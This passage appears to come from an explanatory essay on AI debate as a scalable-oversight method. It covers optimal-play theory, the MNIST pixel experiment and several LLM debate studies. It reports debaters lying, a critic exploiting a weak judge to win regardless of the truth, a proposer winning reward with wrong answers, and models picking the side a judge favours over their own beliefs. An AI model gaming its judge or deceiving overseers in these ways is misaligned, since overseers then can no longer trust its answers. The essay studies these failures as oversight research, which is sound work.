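When both debaters answer and argue optimally, the one who speaks last scores exactly the distance between the two answers. This advantage can be almost as large as the whole scale.

Take the parity question again, with one turn each, but let the judge think that each fact has only a 1% chance of being true. In reality both are true, so the number of true facts is even and the right answer is 0. The judge's estimate depends on how much comes out:

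- With neither fact revealed, the judge puts the chance of an odd number at about 2%.
- With one revealed, the judge is 99% sure that it is the only one.
- With both revealed, the chance is 0.

If the debater arguing for an odd number speaks last, she reveals one of the facts and the estimate ends at 99%. If she speaks first, she reveals neither fact, because her opponent would answer one by revealing the other, so the estimate stays at 2%. Every answer from 2% to 99% is therefore optimal, and the true answer isn't one of them. With a longer list of facts and more turns, the judge could be confident after every statement and still switch sides after the next one.

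### Evidence that adds up

When each fact counts as independent evidence, the judge can multiply the odds in favour of yes by a fixed amount for each fact, whatever else has come out. Each debater simply reveals its strongest evidence, whoever speaks first. On a logarithmic scale,

final log-odds = starting log-odds + the *N* strongest items for yes − the *N* strongest items for no.

L and H are therefore equal, which is why such debates have only one optimal answer. Suppose the judge starts with even odds, six facts each double the odds of yes, and three facts each halve them. The question asks how likely yes is given all the facts, so the right answer is 89% (odds of 8 to 1). If each debater can reveal three facts, they cancel out and the optimal answer is 50%. It rises to 67% with four facts each, 80% with five, and 89% with six, because the debater arguing for no has only three helpful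 facts.

A short debate also favours the side with the strongest single fact. If one fact multiplies the odds of yes by 16 and four facts each halve them, the complete evidence is balanced. But if each debater reveals only one fact, the odds end at 8 to 1 for yes.

Kovařík and Carey point out that a debate can stop early if the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first. Each debater's next item can then be no stronger than their last, so the judge can work out when the debater who is behind can no longer catch up.

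A debate can also come close to the truth with most of the facts still hidden, if the hidden ones have little effect on the answer. In another version of the model, each turn reveals only one binary digit of a fact's value, and each fact on the list can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. With 91 turns, a debater can reveal thirteen digits of the first fact, twelve of the second, and so on down to one digit of the thirteenth. Answers lie between 0 and 1, and by the reasoning in Kovařík and Carey's proof, everything still hidden could then change the answer by less than 0.001. The opponent can't stop the debater from revealing these digits, so even the worst optimal answer is nearly right.

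### Recognising a digit from six pixels

The 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues includes a small experiment with a judge that makes mistakes. The experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that the judge can't see. One names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing single pixels from the inked part of the image, four or six in total, and they can't lie about what a pixel shows. The judge sees only these pixels and picks whichever of the two digits seems more likely.

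The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from random inked pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Irving and colleagues kept it fixed during the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, which debate is supposed to find.

The debaters' moves came from a search program, with no training. At each turn, the program looked for the best pixel to reveal by trying 10,000 continuations and scoring each with the judge. It played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and the liar won the image if it won any of the nine.

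| Pixels revealed | Truth wins when the honest side moves first | Truth wins when the liar moves first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 87.4% | 90.4% |

These figures help identify Alice's best opening, even though the liar was chosen in advance. Nothing in the game depends on chance, so under perfect play each opening either always wins or always loses on a given image. As Irving and colleagues note, moving second is never worse here, because the second player can ignore the first pixel and play as if moving first. So with six pixels, on the 87.4% of images where the truth wins from the first position, it also beats every lie from the second, which makes it Alice's only winning opening on those images.

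On the remaining 12.6% of images, opening with the truth loses. A false opening can win only if it beats the truth when Bob replies with the true answer, which happened on 9.6% of images. So Alice has a winning opening on at most 87.4% + 9.6% = 97% of images. On the other 3% or more, every digit she could name loses, so she has no reason to name the right one. The same calculation with four pixels gives at least 2.9%.

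The 9.6% figure is an upper limit on how often a lie is the best opening, because Bob may have a different lie that beats Alice's. So with this judge, an optimal Alice would be sure to give the right answer on 87.4% of images and a wrong one on at most 9.6%.

The search wasn't perfect, so these figures are approximate. The liar needs only one of nine lies to succeed, so random errors in the search tend to help the liar. To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues averaged over three runs for each lie. With six pixels, this raised the truth's average win rate over both orders from 87.7% to 88.9%. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is large compared with a gap of 3%.

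In another version of the experiment, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge picked any wrong one. With six pixels, the honest side won only 67.4% of the time when it moved first and 81.5% when the liar did. This supports the rule against switching answers in the vacation example, because a liar who has to commit to one answer is much easier to beat than one who can change it to suit the pixels.

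Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't show that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### Debates with assigned sides

The digit experiment gave some evidence about the choice of answer because it tried every possible lie in both speaking orders. Experiments with language models usually can't provide this evidence, because they take a question with two options from an existing test and tell one debater to defend each. This measures how the correct option does against one wrong answer, chosen by whoever wrote the test.

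If both debaters argue optimally, a true opening's value can't exceed its chance of beating the wrong option in the test, because Bob could reply with that option. Its value must therefore be low if it often loses to that option, but even if it usually wins, Bob might have a better lie that nobody tried.

Within these limits, the true answer tends to have an advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. It calls this weak evidence that debate produces truthful information under optimal play. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks and found that all five debaters did better when defending the correct answer, but the advantage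 didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win, and judges became more accurate. But the debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so training couldn't change which answer they opened with.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it. The first debater's answer was correct on 88% of reading questions, 84% of questions without a text or picture, and 71% of questions with images. These percentages measure how often the model was right when the researchers asked it each question directly, without an opponent or a judge, so the debate had no influence on them. The researchers then went back to debates they had already run with assigned sides and picked out the debater who had been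 defending the model's answer.

In open debate, the judge caught a model's sincere wrong answers much more often than when the model argued alone, although it also accepted slightly fewer correct ones. If the same judge had provided the reward for training, a wrong opening answer would have earned less reward with an opponent present.

### Measuring which openings survive criticism

In newer experiments, the debater writes its own answer instead of picking one of two options. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic made the judge 7.3 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution.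 The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. So the critic lowered the value of false openings with little effect on true ones, as premise 3 requires.

In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. These critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. A stronger critic therefore helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge tests what it says.

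Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came closer to measuring the value of an answer in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model then estimated the chance that each solution was right after reading each critique. The researchers used these estimates to simulate a critic who picks the most damaging of ten critiques, and a proposer who picks, from ten solutions, the one that holds up best against that critic. This procedure applies the formula for V(*a*) to a limited list of openings and replies. The researchers then checked whether the chosen solution was correct.

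When the proposer picked the solution that the judge liked best without any critique, accuracy rose by about 20 points on visual puzzles. It fell on programming problems, because the solutions the judge found most convincing were often wrong. Adding a critique generally improved accuracy. Letting the proposer reply to the critique improved it further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

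In this experiment, picking the most damaging critique worked no better overall than picking one at random, even though in theory Bob's best reply separates true openings from false ones. The main set had only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says its method can't detect small effects. One of the researchers later suggested in a comment that extra critiques help mainly because averaging over many of them gives a steadier estimate, and that picking the most damaging one adds little in most settings.

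In one of the group's examples, a false answer loses for the wrong reason. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting at the centre. Claude's program used a made-up formula. A weak critique calculated 6 steps for a centre with two neighbours, which matched the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4 steps for the same case and presented this as a counterexample, and the judge lowered the chance to 0.

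The correct number is 5. The first move reaches one neighbour, and getting from there to the other takes 4 more moves on average. So the formula is wrong, but both critiques miscalculated. The winning critique's wrong answer happened to differ from the formula's. The same mistake could have defeated a correct program, and the judge would have had to redo the calculation to notice.

### Training debaters that choose their own answers

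In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for winning debates about competition-style maths problems, then measured how often its first answer was right, which the earlier studies had not done. They based the reward on the judge's verdicts and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| What the reward was based on | Highest accuracy of Alice's opening |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on Alice's solution | 72.6% |
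| The judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdict and training on the correct answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and the researchers consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to win with wrong answers. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability would help people who can't check the answers, because they wouldn't know when to stop training.

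In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes revealing that she was doing so, but as training went on she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. This suggests that a true opening was the easier way to win. Much the same happened when Alice trained with the judge alone, so the change can't be attributed to Bob.

Whether further turns help seems to depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting Alice reply to Bob with the normal judge. They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, Alice's reply helped, and her accuracy came close to that of debate with the normal judge.

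All of this required limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the experiment that her accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably end with the debaters exploiting the judge. They also worry that a short critique may leave Bob no room to explain a subtle error.

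Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that he may lie. They also mention a concurrent study with easier maths problems, in which Alice became more accurate even though Bob was misleading the judge with spurious criticism. This can happen because, even if the judge wrongly rejects many true answers, Alice still has a reason to tell the truth if the judge rejects false answers more often.

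### When there is no answer to check

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They first asked four language models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. Before a debate, they described to the model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its stated view, then asked the model to choose a side to defend.

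The models tended to choose the side they could expect the judge to favour. A debater that cares only about winning should do this if it thinks the judge's mind is hard to change.

Carro and colleagues told the judge that decided the debates to be objective, so it had no such outlook. With this judge, the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, so they may have lost some debates by choosing the other side. But another model that compared pairs of arguments by the same debater rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as better written, especially in clarity and relevance.

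Carro and colleagues also found that the second speaker had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between taking turns and speaking simultaneously. These results are compatible because the correct side in the 2024 debates was equally likely to speak first or second, so an advantage for the second speaker would have helped the correct side in some debates and hurt it in others.
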